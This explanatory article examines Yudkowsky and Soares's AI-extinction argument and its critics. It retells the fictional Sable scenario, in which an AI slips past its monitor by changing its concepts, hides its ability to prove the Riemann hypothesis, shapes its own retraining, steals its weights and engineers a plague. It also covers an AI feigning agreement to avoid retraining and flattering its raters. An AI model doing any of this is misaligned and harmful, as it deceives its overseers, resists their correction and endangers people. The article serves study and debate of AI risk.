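# Yudkowsky and Soares on how a superintelligent AI could get people to build its robots, and why they expect human extinction

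## What Yudkowsky and Soares claim, and what the headlines changed

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that an AI far more capable than people, made with methods like today's, would pursue goals that nobody chose, obtain physical power with human help, and end human life. Little, Brown and Company published the book on 16 September 2025, and it reached the New York Times bestseller list within weeks. News sites retold the argument in a few hundred words each, and one turned it into a prediction that AI would trick people into building a robot army.

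Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. He left school after eighth grade and taught himself computer science. According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile, he moved to the Bay Area in 2005 to work on what he called friendly AI, and slowly came to think it might be impossible to build. He has influenced the industry more than most of its critics have. In 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, to their first major investor, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He now wants every such company shut down. Soares, MIRI's president, was an engineer at Google until 2014, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

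The first part of their book makes the general case, the second tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable, and the last discusses prevention. They propose an international treaty halting all work that could lead to superintelligence, backed by military force if diplomacy fails. Soares described this proposal in The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*. Reviewers disagreed about the book. In an anniversary post, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's screen name) and Sabien (2026) count Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio among the people who praised it.

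### The claim

A superintelligence is an AI better than every human at almost every mental task, including science, strategy and persuasion. In his interview with Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares dropped the "almost" and required the AI to beat the best human at every mental task. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives a similar definition that also includes economic and military capacities. Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write that essay, which Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) later reposted as a work independent of the book. These differences in definition matter little, because being weak at some minor task would not make an AI safe if it could out-plan and out-argue everyone alive. No laboratory has publicly shown a superintelligence.

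The book's central claim is a conditional sentence with two qualifications. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anybody builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", and with an understanding of AI that is also remotely like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." Lawfare, a site on law and national security, and the New York Times both quoted the sentence in full.

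The qualifications matter because the argument depends on how companies now make AI. Soares told Mounk that engineers do not write a modern model's behaviour line by line, but run an automatic process that adjusts a vast set of numbers until the outputs improve. When a model threatens a reporter, nobody can find the faulty line and correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares make no prediction about a superintelligence built with a real science of how such systems acquire goals.

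The phrase "anything remotely like" is vague, so readers can disagree about how much room it leaves. The New York Times reporter asked Yudkowsky whether progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, had given people better means of control. Yudkowsky answered that this was like asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed their mind about rocks falling off cliffs. So he does not expect steady improvement of present methods to make the condition stop applying. Someone who thinks a few more years of ordinary safety research could do that can accept the sentence as written and still reject the book's practical conclusion.

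### The robot army

On the evening of 25 September 2025, nine days after the book came out, the British website LADbible published *Experts claim AI will trick humans into creating 'superintelligent' robot army* (Moorhouse, 2025), which said that two experts foresaw an army capable of wiping out humanity. It appears to be the earliest news report to use the phrase "robot army" about the book, though an older one may exist. The Yeshiva World, an Orthodox Jewish news site, covered the book at about the same time. Its article had several of the same quotations and the same odds of human extinction but did not mention a robot army, so both writers may well have worked from an earlier article.

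Moorhouse doesn't quote Yudkowsky and Soares mentioning robots. The robots come from his asides about machines that already compete in sports and robot soldiers that armed forces might soon want, and from a film still with a caption about a coming robot army.

Moorhouse's quotations also omit parts of the original text. The central sentence goes from "builds an artificial superintelligence" to "then everyone", leaving out both qualifications without an ellipsis. A more damaging cut is in a passage on how a superintelligent adversary would behave. BroBible's *Scientists Warn ‘Everyone, Everywhere’ Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed* includes a longer version, in which the adversary would hide its abilities and make itself indispensable, or escape notice, until it could win outright. If necessary, it could "attempt many takeover approaches simultaneously", where takeover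 means gaining control of the world that people cannot reverse. The passage ends with the statement that "only one of them needs to work" for humanity to go extinct. Moorhouse kept this ending but dropped the sentence about the many approaches, so "them" has nothing to refer to, and most readers who see the quotation next to a picture of robots will think it means the robots.

That cut removed the many-routes argument, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's main reason for confidence. They argue that the outcome is predictable although the path is not, because any one of many paths would be enough. Soares compares this to playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, where he knows Carlsen would win but not which piece would deliver mate. Suppose an AI had ten independent ways to take over, each with a one-in-five chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power,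 or about 0.11, so at least one succeeds about 89 percent of the time. That figure depends on the routes being independent. If one event would block all ten, such as engineers noticing early and cutting the power, then ten routes give the AI little better odds than one.

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how software could act on the physical world. An AI with an internet connection could get people to help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. It could also take control of robots by hacking them or persuading someone, though AI companies might hand over whole fleets themselves, "while congratulating themselves on their boldness". They also think it plausible that a superintelligence would need no robots, only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". Soares described a similar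 range of possibilities to ABC News six days before the LADbible article. In Good Morning America's *New book claims superintelligent AI development is racing toward global catastrophe* (2025), he suggests that AI might take over robots, create dangerous viruses, or build infrastructure that overwhelms humanity.

Most of the headline therefore has some basis. Yudkowsky and Soares list deception among the AI's possible methods and robots among its possible tools, and they conclude that humans would go extinct. Moorhouse's mistake was to link these into a single chain, in which the AI has to deceive people to get robots and has to use the robots to kill. That version is much easier to dismiss. Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, told The Spectator that anyone with a killer robot behind them need only shut the door, because the robot could not open it. Even if that worked against robots, it would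 not stop a laboratory from filling a well-paid order that an AI sent by email.

Yudkowsky and Soares bear a little of the blame, because their book's title drops the qualification about current techniques, as Moorhouse did. They were blunt on purpose. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening," Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025) in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

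### Five premises

Without any particular route, the argument still needs five things to be true of a superintelligence that someone makes with present methods.

1. Its goals would not be the ones its makers intended. An AI of this kind is misaligned. Yudkowsky told ABC News that people lack "the technical capacity to make something that wants to help us". Misalignment does not require malice, or even a goal that sounds dangerous.

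2. People would supply its physical means, whether it tricked them or they were willing. In the order of events that AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) sets out, an AI first persuades, pays or blackmails individuals, and gains control of complex machinery and robotics only later. Soares expects volunteers too. Some people, he told The Spectator, would "gleefully" give it the tools.

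3. It could come to do without people. A self-sufficient AI has enough robots, factories, mines and power plants to maintain and multiply itself with no human labour. An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would soon lose its electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares think there may be a short cut through molecular machines, engineered devices on the scale of the proteins in living cells, which could replace ordinary factories.

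4. People would not stop it in time. Either they would not notice, or they would notice and fail to act together, or they would act when it was already too late for action to work.

5. Everyone would then die. The authors' reason has to do with instrumental goals, meaning things an AI pursues because they help with whatever else it wants, such as raw materials, energy or not being switched off. People need the same materials and might reach for the switch. Extinction here means the death of every human being, which is a stronger claim than takeover. An AI could rule the world and keep people alive in it, and a plague could kill billions and leave survivors.

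MIRI's essay *The Problem* divides the case differently. It starts from the claim that AI progress has no ceiling at human level, and it separates the question of whether a superintelligence would have goals from the question of whether those goals would be the wrong ones. The five premises above assume there is no such ceiling, because the book's conditional starts from someone having built a superintelligence.

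### How sure they are

The book states its central claim without a "probably". Other statements are slightly more guarded. *The Problem* calls human extinction "the expected outcome", and Soares told Mounk that everyone dying is "the most likely outcome". Soares plainly means much more than a 51 percent chance, since he also told The Spectator that if people rush ahead with present knowledge "we'll just die". MIRI treats this certainty as an asset. When Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked the institute why he should fund it over its better-connected rivals, it answered "moral clarity". Alexander says most people in AI safety put the danger between 5 and 30 percent.

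The precise figures in the press are secondhand. The New York Times reporter recalls Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting that there was a 99.5 percent chance AI would kill him. Moorhouse and The Yeshiva World both attribute a range of 95 to 99.5 percent to Yudkowsky and Soares, but neither reports when or where they gave it. The two articles also differ on what the range measures. The Yeshiva World gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, while Moorhouse gives it as the chance of AI "enslaving or wiping out" humanity, which also includes takeovers that leave enslaved survivors. It is unclear whether the range assumes that someone builds a superintelligence.

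Yudkowsky has lost patience with such estimates. "Stop making up these numbers," he told the same New York Times reporter, adding that if the probability is large and the date unknown, people should deal with it. He has reason to be wary of forecasts with dates, since BroBible notes that he once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. That failed forecast is a reason to discount his confidence, but it doesn't affect whether the argument's premises are true.

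Soares does give unconditional odds. In September 2025 his best guess was that a child born that day was more likely to be killed by AI than to finish high school. If those deaths come before graduation and nine in ten of the surviving children would graduate, that works out to nearly even odds over about eighteen years. In October 2026 Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, asked him on a podcast whether he saw a better than 50 percent chance that humans would be gone in ten years. Gioino reports that Soares answered "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". Soares also said that he does not save for retirement.

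The October figure combines the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence within the decade with the chance that everyone then dies. If Soares puts the chance of everyone dying at 95 percent or above, he need only put the chance of somebody building it at about 53 percent to reach that figure. He can therefore be nearly certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone and still tell Thompson, of extinction itself, "I don't think it's inevitable." A treaty would lower the chance that one is built without changing how likely it would be to kill everyone.

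Near-certainty about the conditional requires each of the five premises to be very likely. If each has a 90 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five hold together only 59 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent overall takes about 99 percent on each, and reaching 99.5 percent takes about 99.9. This calculation is somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares, because their conclusion can still hold if certain premises fail. For example, an AI that seized its robots by hacking would not need anyone to hand them over. But the conclusion fails if the AI turns out to want what its makers intended, or if people do stop it in time.

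## The book's own example: the story of Sable

Chapters 7 to 9 of the book follow one fictional AI, Sable, from a test run to the end of human life a few years later. For most of that time, Sable is clever but depends on people and companies, who repeatedly supply what it lacks, usually without knowing they are doing so.

SuperSummary's study guide outlines the plot chapter by chapter. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes many of the key passages word for word. It accompanies a 40-minute video retelling by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In those passages and on the authors' website, the company that makes Sable is called Galvanic. Scott Alexander calls it DeepAI in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, but he wrote before the book came out, so the name may have changed late.

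### One night on 200,000 chips

Galvanic has just finished training Sable. To find out what it can do, the company runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and gives it a list of hard mathematical problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Unlike the models of 2025, Sable has a lasting memory and reasons mostly in strings of 16,384 numbers instead of words. It also gets better the more machines it runs on at once. Galvanic's scientists call this a "parallel scaling law", and nobody knows beforehand how far the improvement will go. Each chip produces a hundred numerical thoughts per second, so the run produces just over a trillion. If each thought were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think a trillion.

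Sable gives about 13,000 parallel lines of thought to the mathematics and uses the rest to learn and to improve how it thinks. Galvanic has trained it not to try to escape, and a smaller AI watches for forbidden reasoning. Within an hour, though, Sable is thinking in something like a new language, with different concepts as well as different symbols. The change is like going from explaining lightning through angry gods to explaining it through meteorology. The monitor learned to recognise the old concepts, so it raises no alarm.

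Sable now works out that it could get more of what it wants outside Galvanic's control. It has no internet connection, but Galvanic's engineers give it a way out the next morning, when they train the model further on its answers by gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of a model's numbers that Soares described to Mounk. Sable has prepared for this by repeating certain thoughts while it solved the problems, so the training strengthens those thoughts along with its mathematical ability. It has proved a few modest theorems and could have proved the Riemann hypothesis too, but that "would earn Sable more attention than it wants". The engineers are pleased with the results, and within days Galvanic is selling Sable to corporate customers.

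### Money, helpers and a disease

On the customers' networks, copies of Sable begin to coordinate. They first need a copy that nobody is watching, so they steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. The file is eight terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in about eighteen hours. Yudkowsky and Soares leave the method open. Corporate spies might take the file, or Sable might exploit a software flaw or hide the data in legitimate transfers. Sable then needs chips to run on, and it gets the use of 2,000 through some mixture of stolen cryptocurrency, bank fraud, blackmail and capacity diverted from server farms. That is one percent of the hardware it had during the test, so by its own scaling law the escaped Sable should be considerably less intelligent than the one that planned the escape.

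Sable wants to be smarter but has no safe way to do it. More gradient descent would change its goals, and it does not understand itself well enough to redesign itself by hand. Sable has the same alignment problem with its successors that Galvanic had with Sable, so it settles for spreading more widely. Galvanic is about to release Sable-mini, a smaller model trained to imitate the large one. Sable's copies break into the company's systems and overwrite the finished weights with their own, and Galvanic then distributes Sable's design to the public under its own brand.

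For two months Sable-mini raises money and recruits people. It befriends the lonely, runs scams, supplies criminals with tools and earns wages as a remote freelancer, using AI-generated video for the interviews. Alexander mentions users who believe Sable is their boyfriend and want to prove their love. One human go-between keeps some advanced robots for it in a remote barn. Bribed researchers and dubious foreign laboratories give it access to biological research.

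By the fifth month, Sable worries most that another company might build an AI that could compete with it. It corrupts rival companies' training runs and turns their researchers against them, but some military laboratories keep their computers off any network. It wants people everywhere to be weaker while the power stations and chip factories keep running.

Sable does this with a disease. It makes a version of itself, Sable-mini, that is brilliant at biomedicine but too limited elsewhere to do anything but follow orders. Sable-mini designs a contagious virus, which escapes from an institute in San Francisco where a researcher believed he was making something beneficial. The virus feels like a mild cold and causes cancers about a month later. Each patient needs an individual cure, which Sable-mini can propose after analyzing the patient's genome for an hour. Humanity gives it every GPU in the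 world. If an hour means an hour on a single chip, treating 8.3 billion people once within a month would take about eleven million chips running day and night. Human researchers make Sable-mini more efficient, halving the time per patient within a week. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead.

### The androids

Sable does not kill everybody at once because it is not yet self-sufficient. Alexander writes that it "couldn't survive after the lights went out" and nobody maintained the data centres. It also needs more computing power and time to solve its own alignment problem. A treatable disease lets Sable keep alive the workers it depends on, by controlling who is treated, and leads people to hand over the computing power themselves. A disproportionate number of AI researchers die early, having attended a conference in San Francisco as the virus began to spread.

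The deaths leave jobs empty, and resistance to automation disappears. A year later the cancers return in people who had been treated. Factories begin to produce humanoid robots to replace dead workers, and the number of robots grows as more people die.

This is the nearest the book comes to a robot army. The study guide does not name the factories' builders, but in Alexander's summary Sable has already put some of its own resources into automated robotics factories. Either way, the androids work openly beside the surviving humans, in a society that badly needs the labour and does not know that Sable caused the shortage. LADbible's headline was right that the story involves a trick and robots, but nobody in it is deceived about what the factories make. The androids keep the infrastructure running rather than fight. The virus does the killing, so Rodney Brooks's advice to shut the door would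 not save anyone.

The androids matter to the argument because they end Sable's dependence on human workers. Each one makes one more worker unnecessary, and the survivors have every reason to want another. The plot may not need the plague to get them built, since companies might buy such machines because they cost less than staff. The plague mainly speeds this up and removes anyone who might have objected.

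After another year, the reader enters the story as a patient whose AI doctor has found cancer. Then, about three years after the test run, Sable finally understands how its own mind works. It can now write a smarter version of itself that keeps its goals, and that version writes a smarter one, and so on until the result is a superintelligence. Sable was responsible for the theft, the disease and the androids before it became superintelligent.

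The superintelligence no longer needs people. In about a week it develops molecular machines that copy themselves from elements common in the air and may double in number every hour. This is probably the most speculative step in the plot. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably then kill the remaining humans on purpose. If it did not, they would die as a side effect of what it builds. Its fusion reactors give off so much heat that the oceans boil, and even without that heat, its solar collectors would destroy the crops or block out the sun. It turns the Earth into computers, factories and probes bound for other stars. In a one-line answer on their website, Yudkowsky and Soares call this ending their "actual best guess" at what is physically possible.

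### Why they told it this way

Yudkowsky and Soares say in a coda to the story that only its ending is a prediction, and they repeat the chess comparison with the program Stockfish in Carlsen's place. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they chose their opening because it was "plausible and easy to write". They set it close to the present for the same reason, and say they are uncertain whether anything like it will happen soon. The story "arbitrarily follows one route among many", and their case rests on the arguments in Part I of the book.

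Yudkowsky and Soares also slowed the story down. They write in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped from the opening of chapter 7 to the contents of chapter 9. That would have removed the stolen money, the helpers, the plague and the androids. They consider such a leap entirely plausible but thought readers would find it less so. Human help fills most of the story partly because, for readers' sake, they chose a version in which the AI stays fairly weak for as long as possible.

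The same web page describes other ways the story could begin. AI progress might stall for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. Or there might be no breakthrough, and AIs might spread through the economy while people patch their odd behaviour, until one day the AIs are able to exclude humanity if they act together. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that readers who remain unpersuaded write a detailed story of their own. In their experience, optimistic stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless.

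This is a fair account of what a story can do, and it limits what the Sable story can prove. A detailed plot can show that the parts of an argument fit together, but not that events are likely to unfold that way, because every added detail is another thing that might not happen. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on "vague theoretical arguments" illustrated with parables, and they point out that a whole part of it is devoted to Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that the story was never their evidence, but then a reader who finds it gripping should be no more convinced than before.

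The story illustrates the many-routes argument and some of its limits. Sable usually has several ways to get each thing it needs, but it needs several things in a row. Suppose it has three independent ways of taking each step, each with an even chance of working. It would then complete any one step 87.5 percent of the time, but seven steps in a row only 39 percent of the time. A patient AI could do better by trying again after a failure, as long as failures didn't expose it. But every later step depends on the alarm not going off during that first hour. One good monitor then would have blocked every route, at least for this AI.

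### Objections to the plot

Alexander recommends the book to ordinary readers but dislikes its middle section, which he compares to "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". His main complaint is about parallel scaling. He does not think anything like it exists, and although it could be invented, it happens to produce exactly what Yudkowsky and Soares need, a single AI that goes from safe to dangerous in one night. People who put the danger lower generally expect many competing AIs to improve over years, which would give companies some time to catch the early bad ones. If Yudkowsky and Soares think something like parallel scaling is likely, he argues, this is their real disagreement with everybody else, and they should have defended it at length. If they don't, he sees no reason to include it except "to rig the game in their favor".

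Alexander compares the Sable story with *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write, in which an AI becomes misaligned during ordinary testing, goes on sale for ordinary reasons and gradually receives control of the economy because that makes money. He suspects Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from about 2005, who thought nobody would be foolish enough to give an AI such power. That would explain why Sable needs hacking and a plague to gain power that Alexander expects investors would compete to give it.

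Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their gradual opening, the one that ends on a Tuesday, needs no parallel scaling. AI in Context also removed parallel scaling from its video, where Sable thinks in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains its own weights, and concluded that "more capable versions of the technology we already have might be sufficient". The plot therefore works without parallel scaling, but Alexander's objection still stands, because the main effect of parallel scaling was to remove the period of warning. In a gradual story, people see weaker misaligned AIs first, and Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that people would waste that chance. When asked why only one AI is as smart as Sable, they answer that this is partly because it is realistic, which Alexander disputes.

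Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects to how little everyone else in the story does. Galvanic does no real safety testing, and hundreds of companies adopt Sable just as uncritically. No government has meaningful AI rules. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus thinks these assumptions were already unrealistic in 2025 and would be far less realistic by the time an AI could do what Sable does.

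Kraus somewhat overstates his case on testing. Galvanic has AI supervisors watching its models and sets honeypots (staged chances to misbehave) for them. It had also checked its half-dozen safeguards against earlier models. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* Yudkowsky and Soares say that they put the company towards the paranoid end of the realistic range, so that nobody could say Sable won only because its makers took no precautions. The failure is more specific than Kraus allows, because the safeguards worked on the previous kind of mind and nobody checked whether they still worked on Sable before selling it.

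The story also gives its characters a reason not to suspect an AI of causing the plague. The arrested researcher says an AI suggested the project, but the logs show his model repeatedly warning him against it. That may explain why the police miss the AI's role, but hardly why every intelligence agency, rival laboratory and epidemiologist in the world misses it for two more years, while a single company's model takes over medicine.

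The companion page *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* counts the carelessness of Galvanic, and of everyone else, among the plot's weakest points. Galvanic could have declined to wire so many GPUs together, or shut Sable down at the first warning signs. Yudkowsky and Soares expect real companies to blunder sooner and more stupidly. They also think caution at one company only delays things, because a more reckless one will go ahead, so they want to stop the story before it starts. Their disagreement with Kraus is narrower than it looks, because all three think people could prevent Sable. Kraus thinks visible trouble along the way may well push people to do so, while Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect that without a drastic change of course.

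Kraus adds that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable gets past, for example by guarding the weights or the biology laboratories better. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that a superintelligence would find another way, perhaps by starting a religion or by buying robots to build its own laboratory. Their answer is reasonable for a superintelligence, but it does not cover Sable, which is not superintelligent when it steals its weights or spreads its virus. It has 2,000 chips, cannot improve itself and relies on a man with a barn, so better security might well stop it.

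### The Riemann hypothesis

Fourteen months after the book appeared, an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Sable had pretended it could not do. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checkers.

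The match is less of a coincidence than it seems, because people who write about AI risk have used the Riemann hypothesis as an example for decades. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the forum LessWrong last updated in 2020, describes an AI that turns the solar system into computers to prove the hypothesis, and tentatively traces the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Yudkowsky and Soares needed a feat that any reader would recognise as extraordinary, and proving the hypothesis was the obvious choice.

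The proof does bear on one assumption in the story, that an AI still well short of superintelligence might soon be capable of such a proof. Many informed people doubted it. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof, and forecasters on the website Metaculus had it around 2035 only a week before. On mathematics, Yudkowsky and Soares's near-term setting looks better than it did in 2025. The proof also sharpens Kraus's objection. He doubted that the world would still be so unguarded once AIs reached Sable's level, and in this one respect they now have.

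Sable had one night and no human partner, whereas Alpöge steered Claude towards the proof with what Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, calls "judicious and patient prompting". By Alpöge's account, though, Claude far outpaced him near the end. His timeline of the advances behind the proof covers about six weeks. The proof also doesn't show that a model can rob a bank, win over a lonely stranger or design a disease. Williams raises the possibility that this level of ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

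Yudkowsky drew a darker conclusion in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He called the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He expects the same methods to make AI good at anything that can be tested, including building better AI. The post does not mention Sable, and neither he nor Soares seems to have linked the proof to the story in public. The story is more cautious than the post about AI building better AI, since Sable can prove the hypothesis on its first night but still needs three years to learn how to improve itself safely.

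Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, takes the opposite view. He argues that Claude became a superhuman mathematician while remaining trustworthy enough to leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks. It did not hack into a university to look for someone else's solution, or persuade Alpöge to try an easier problem. This is some evidence for Snider's view, though weak, because a model behaving like Sable would have kept the proof to itself. But Galvanic's engineers also had a hard-working model and good results the next morning. If some other model had found a proof and hidden it, there would have been no announcement, so the canary Yudkowsky describes warns only of AIs that are willing to show what they can do.

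## Why the AI would have goals its makers did not choose

Claude's good behaviour while it worked on the Riemann hypothesis would not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares much. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that modern AIs are helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time. But an AI might behave this way either because it deeply wants to help or because it has stranger drives that happen to favour helpfulness under ordinary conditions. They think present methods produce the second kind of AI, and that it will behave differently once it can arrange conditions it likes better.

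### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AIs as "grown, not crafted", because engineers write the training process but not the numbers it produces. As Kraus points out, nobody can look at 500 billion such numbers and work out what the model will do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will turn into behaviour.

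This limits what a company can put into a model. A company that wants an honest model can only reward answers that look honest, whereas a programmer can write a rule directly into ordinary software. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that it predicts human raters will score highly. A model can earn high scores by being honest or by telling raters what they like to hear, and the company can't tell from the scores which habit the training has strengthened. MIRI considers flattery one of the method's predictable problems, and expects the method to fail completely once AIs propose things that their raters aren't clever enough to judge.

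Researchers can also try to look inside the model. MIRI quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who said in June 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work". Interpretability methods have improved since then, but in September 2026 they still let Anthropic draw only weak conclusions about whether one of its models believed what it was writing.

### How training produces something like wanting

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mind which "is being trained to succeed" is "being trained to want". They are describing how it behaves, not claiming that it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish behaves as if it wanted to win. It defends its pieces, lays traps, changes its plans as soon as an opponent interferes with them, and never goes easy on anyone. Whether it has any inner experience makes no difference to someone playing against it.

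Training could produce this behaviour even if the engineers never thought about it, because long tasks go wrong in ways nobody foresees. Suppose a task has fifty steps and each step fails one time in ten. An AI that gives up at the first failure finishes about 0.5 percent of the time. An AI that retries each failed step once, with the same chance of success, finishes about 60 percent of the time. A process that rewards finished tasks will therefore reward persistence over a hundred times as often as giving up.

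In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI might cure Alzheimer's disease with good intuitions about drugs and little initiative. They think curing ageing would take an AI that plans its own experiments and keeps going when they fail. Companies want the cures and will keep pushing for AIs that can deliver them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a computer-security exercise in which an AI showed an early sign of such drive, though its makers had trained it to solve general puzzles rather than to hack.

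This part of the argument is hard to dispute, since companies advertise AIs that work for hours without supervision. It does not yet establish which goals the AI will pursue so persistently.

### The red barn and the chatbot Mink

On another page of the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI trained to paint a barn red. Several different drives would get the barn painted. The AI might like moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, seeing bright colours, or getting approving looks from its owner, and it would most likely end up with a mixture of such drives. While there is a barn to paint and an owner watching, it would behave exactly as if it wanted red barns. If it became much smarter and could choose its own surroundings, it might never paint again.

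Their main evidence for this is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but humans evolved separate likings for hot meals, sharp axes, popular friends and attractive mates, rather than a single overriding wish for as many descendants as possible. Those likings led to children for a very long time, but then people became clever enough to invent birth control. Sperm and egg banks gave people a chance to have hundreds of offspring, but people did not rush to donate.

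Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll asking whether people would pay a shady superbeing one dollar to put one of their chromosomes into each of a million children born next year. People have 46 chromosomes, so in genetic terms this equals about 21,739 children, far more than any ancestor could have had. About 49 percent of more than 1,500 respondents refused. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, because many respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and some may have distrusted the superbeing.

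The book applies the comparison to a chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users engaged in conversation. Scott Alexander retells the example on Astral Codex Ten. In the simplest version, which Yudkowsky and Soares say is too simple to be realistic, a superintelligent Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat with constant delight. They then add complications:

- With a minor one, Mink prefers artificial chat partners, as some men prefer cartoon women to real ones. It kills all humans and builds better partners.

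- With a modest one, certain odd inputs set off Mink's sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation, much as opioids outdo ordinary pleasures. Its artificial partners send it strings of gibberish forever.

- With a big one, Mink comes to prefer angry partners to happy ones. There is no particular reason for this, but people would have had trouble predicting the peacock's tail as well.

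The caged humans are what happens when an AI fulfills its makers' wish too literally. MIRI thinks developers are far from having that problem, because they cannot yet make an AI want any particular thing. The complications are examples of this deeper failure, in which the makers ask for engagement and get an AI that wants something that used to go along with it. During training, Mink says it wants good conversations with people, because saying so keeps the company happy. It may believe this, just as someone who has never heard of heroin would honestly say they don't want any.

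The drives that lead Sable to escape begin in the same way. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* Yudkowsky and Soares explain that training gave Sable tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill, to probe the boundaries of every problem and never to waste a scarce resource. All three are useful for mathematics. By the night of the test, Sable no longer pursues knowledge and skill only to solve the problems.

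The Mink example shows how far a goal could drift, but it isn't evidence of how far goals usually drift. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the complications to be absurd, and maximising engagement is a cruder aim than the honesty and helpfulness that companies now try to train. Human evolution is better evidence because it really happened, though only once. It is also less bleak than the Mink example, since most people still like children and many want to have them.

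### From odd goals to machinery

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on two claims from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence alone would not make Mink kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, so people can predict some of what an AI would do without knowing its final goal.

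MIRI's example is an AI that wants to move a ball up a hill. Switching the AI off or giving it a new goal would leave the ball at the bottom, so it has a reason to avoid both, even if it has no fear of death. If it knows that its engineers will retrain it once they discover what it wants, it does better by seeming to agree with them until they can no longer retrain it. More energy, money and equipment would help it move the ball, and would also help an AI whose goal involved gibberish or bright colours.

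In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine themselves in the AI's place. It would first avoid worrying anyone. Then it would get a copy of itself running where nobody is watching, perhaps in a solar-powered trailer in a desert, so that it could survive even if people shut down the internet. But people could still stop it as long as they make its chips and run its power stations. So it would want its own supply chains and factories, and it might start on these by hiring people who don't know about each other to do small jobs that raise no suspicion. It would want machinery to replace human workers because they could refuse to go on working.

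Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to prefer quick plans, since a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. They say it would also face a deadline it doesn't control, because people might build a competing superintelligence, and they admit that this could push a young AI into acting before it is ready. That admission helps their critics a little, since an AI that has to hurry may make mistakes that people notice.

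### What engineers can do and evolution could not

Kraus thinks the book relies too heavily on natural selection. Evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check its progress, try clever test cases and change course. Such an engineer would presumably have noticed the liking for sugar. AI companies can take all of these steps, and they also have to sell useful products and obey the law.

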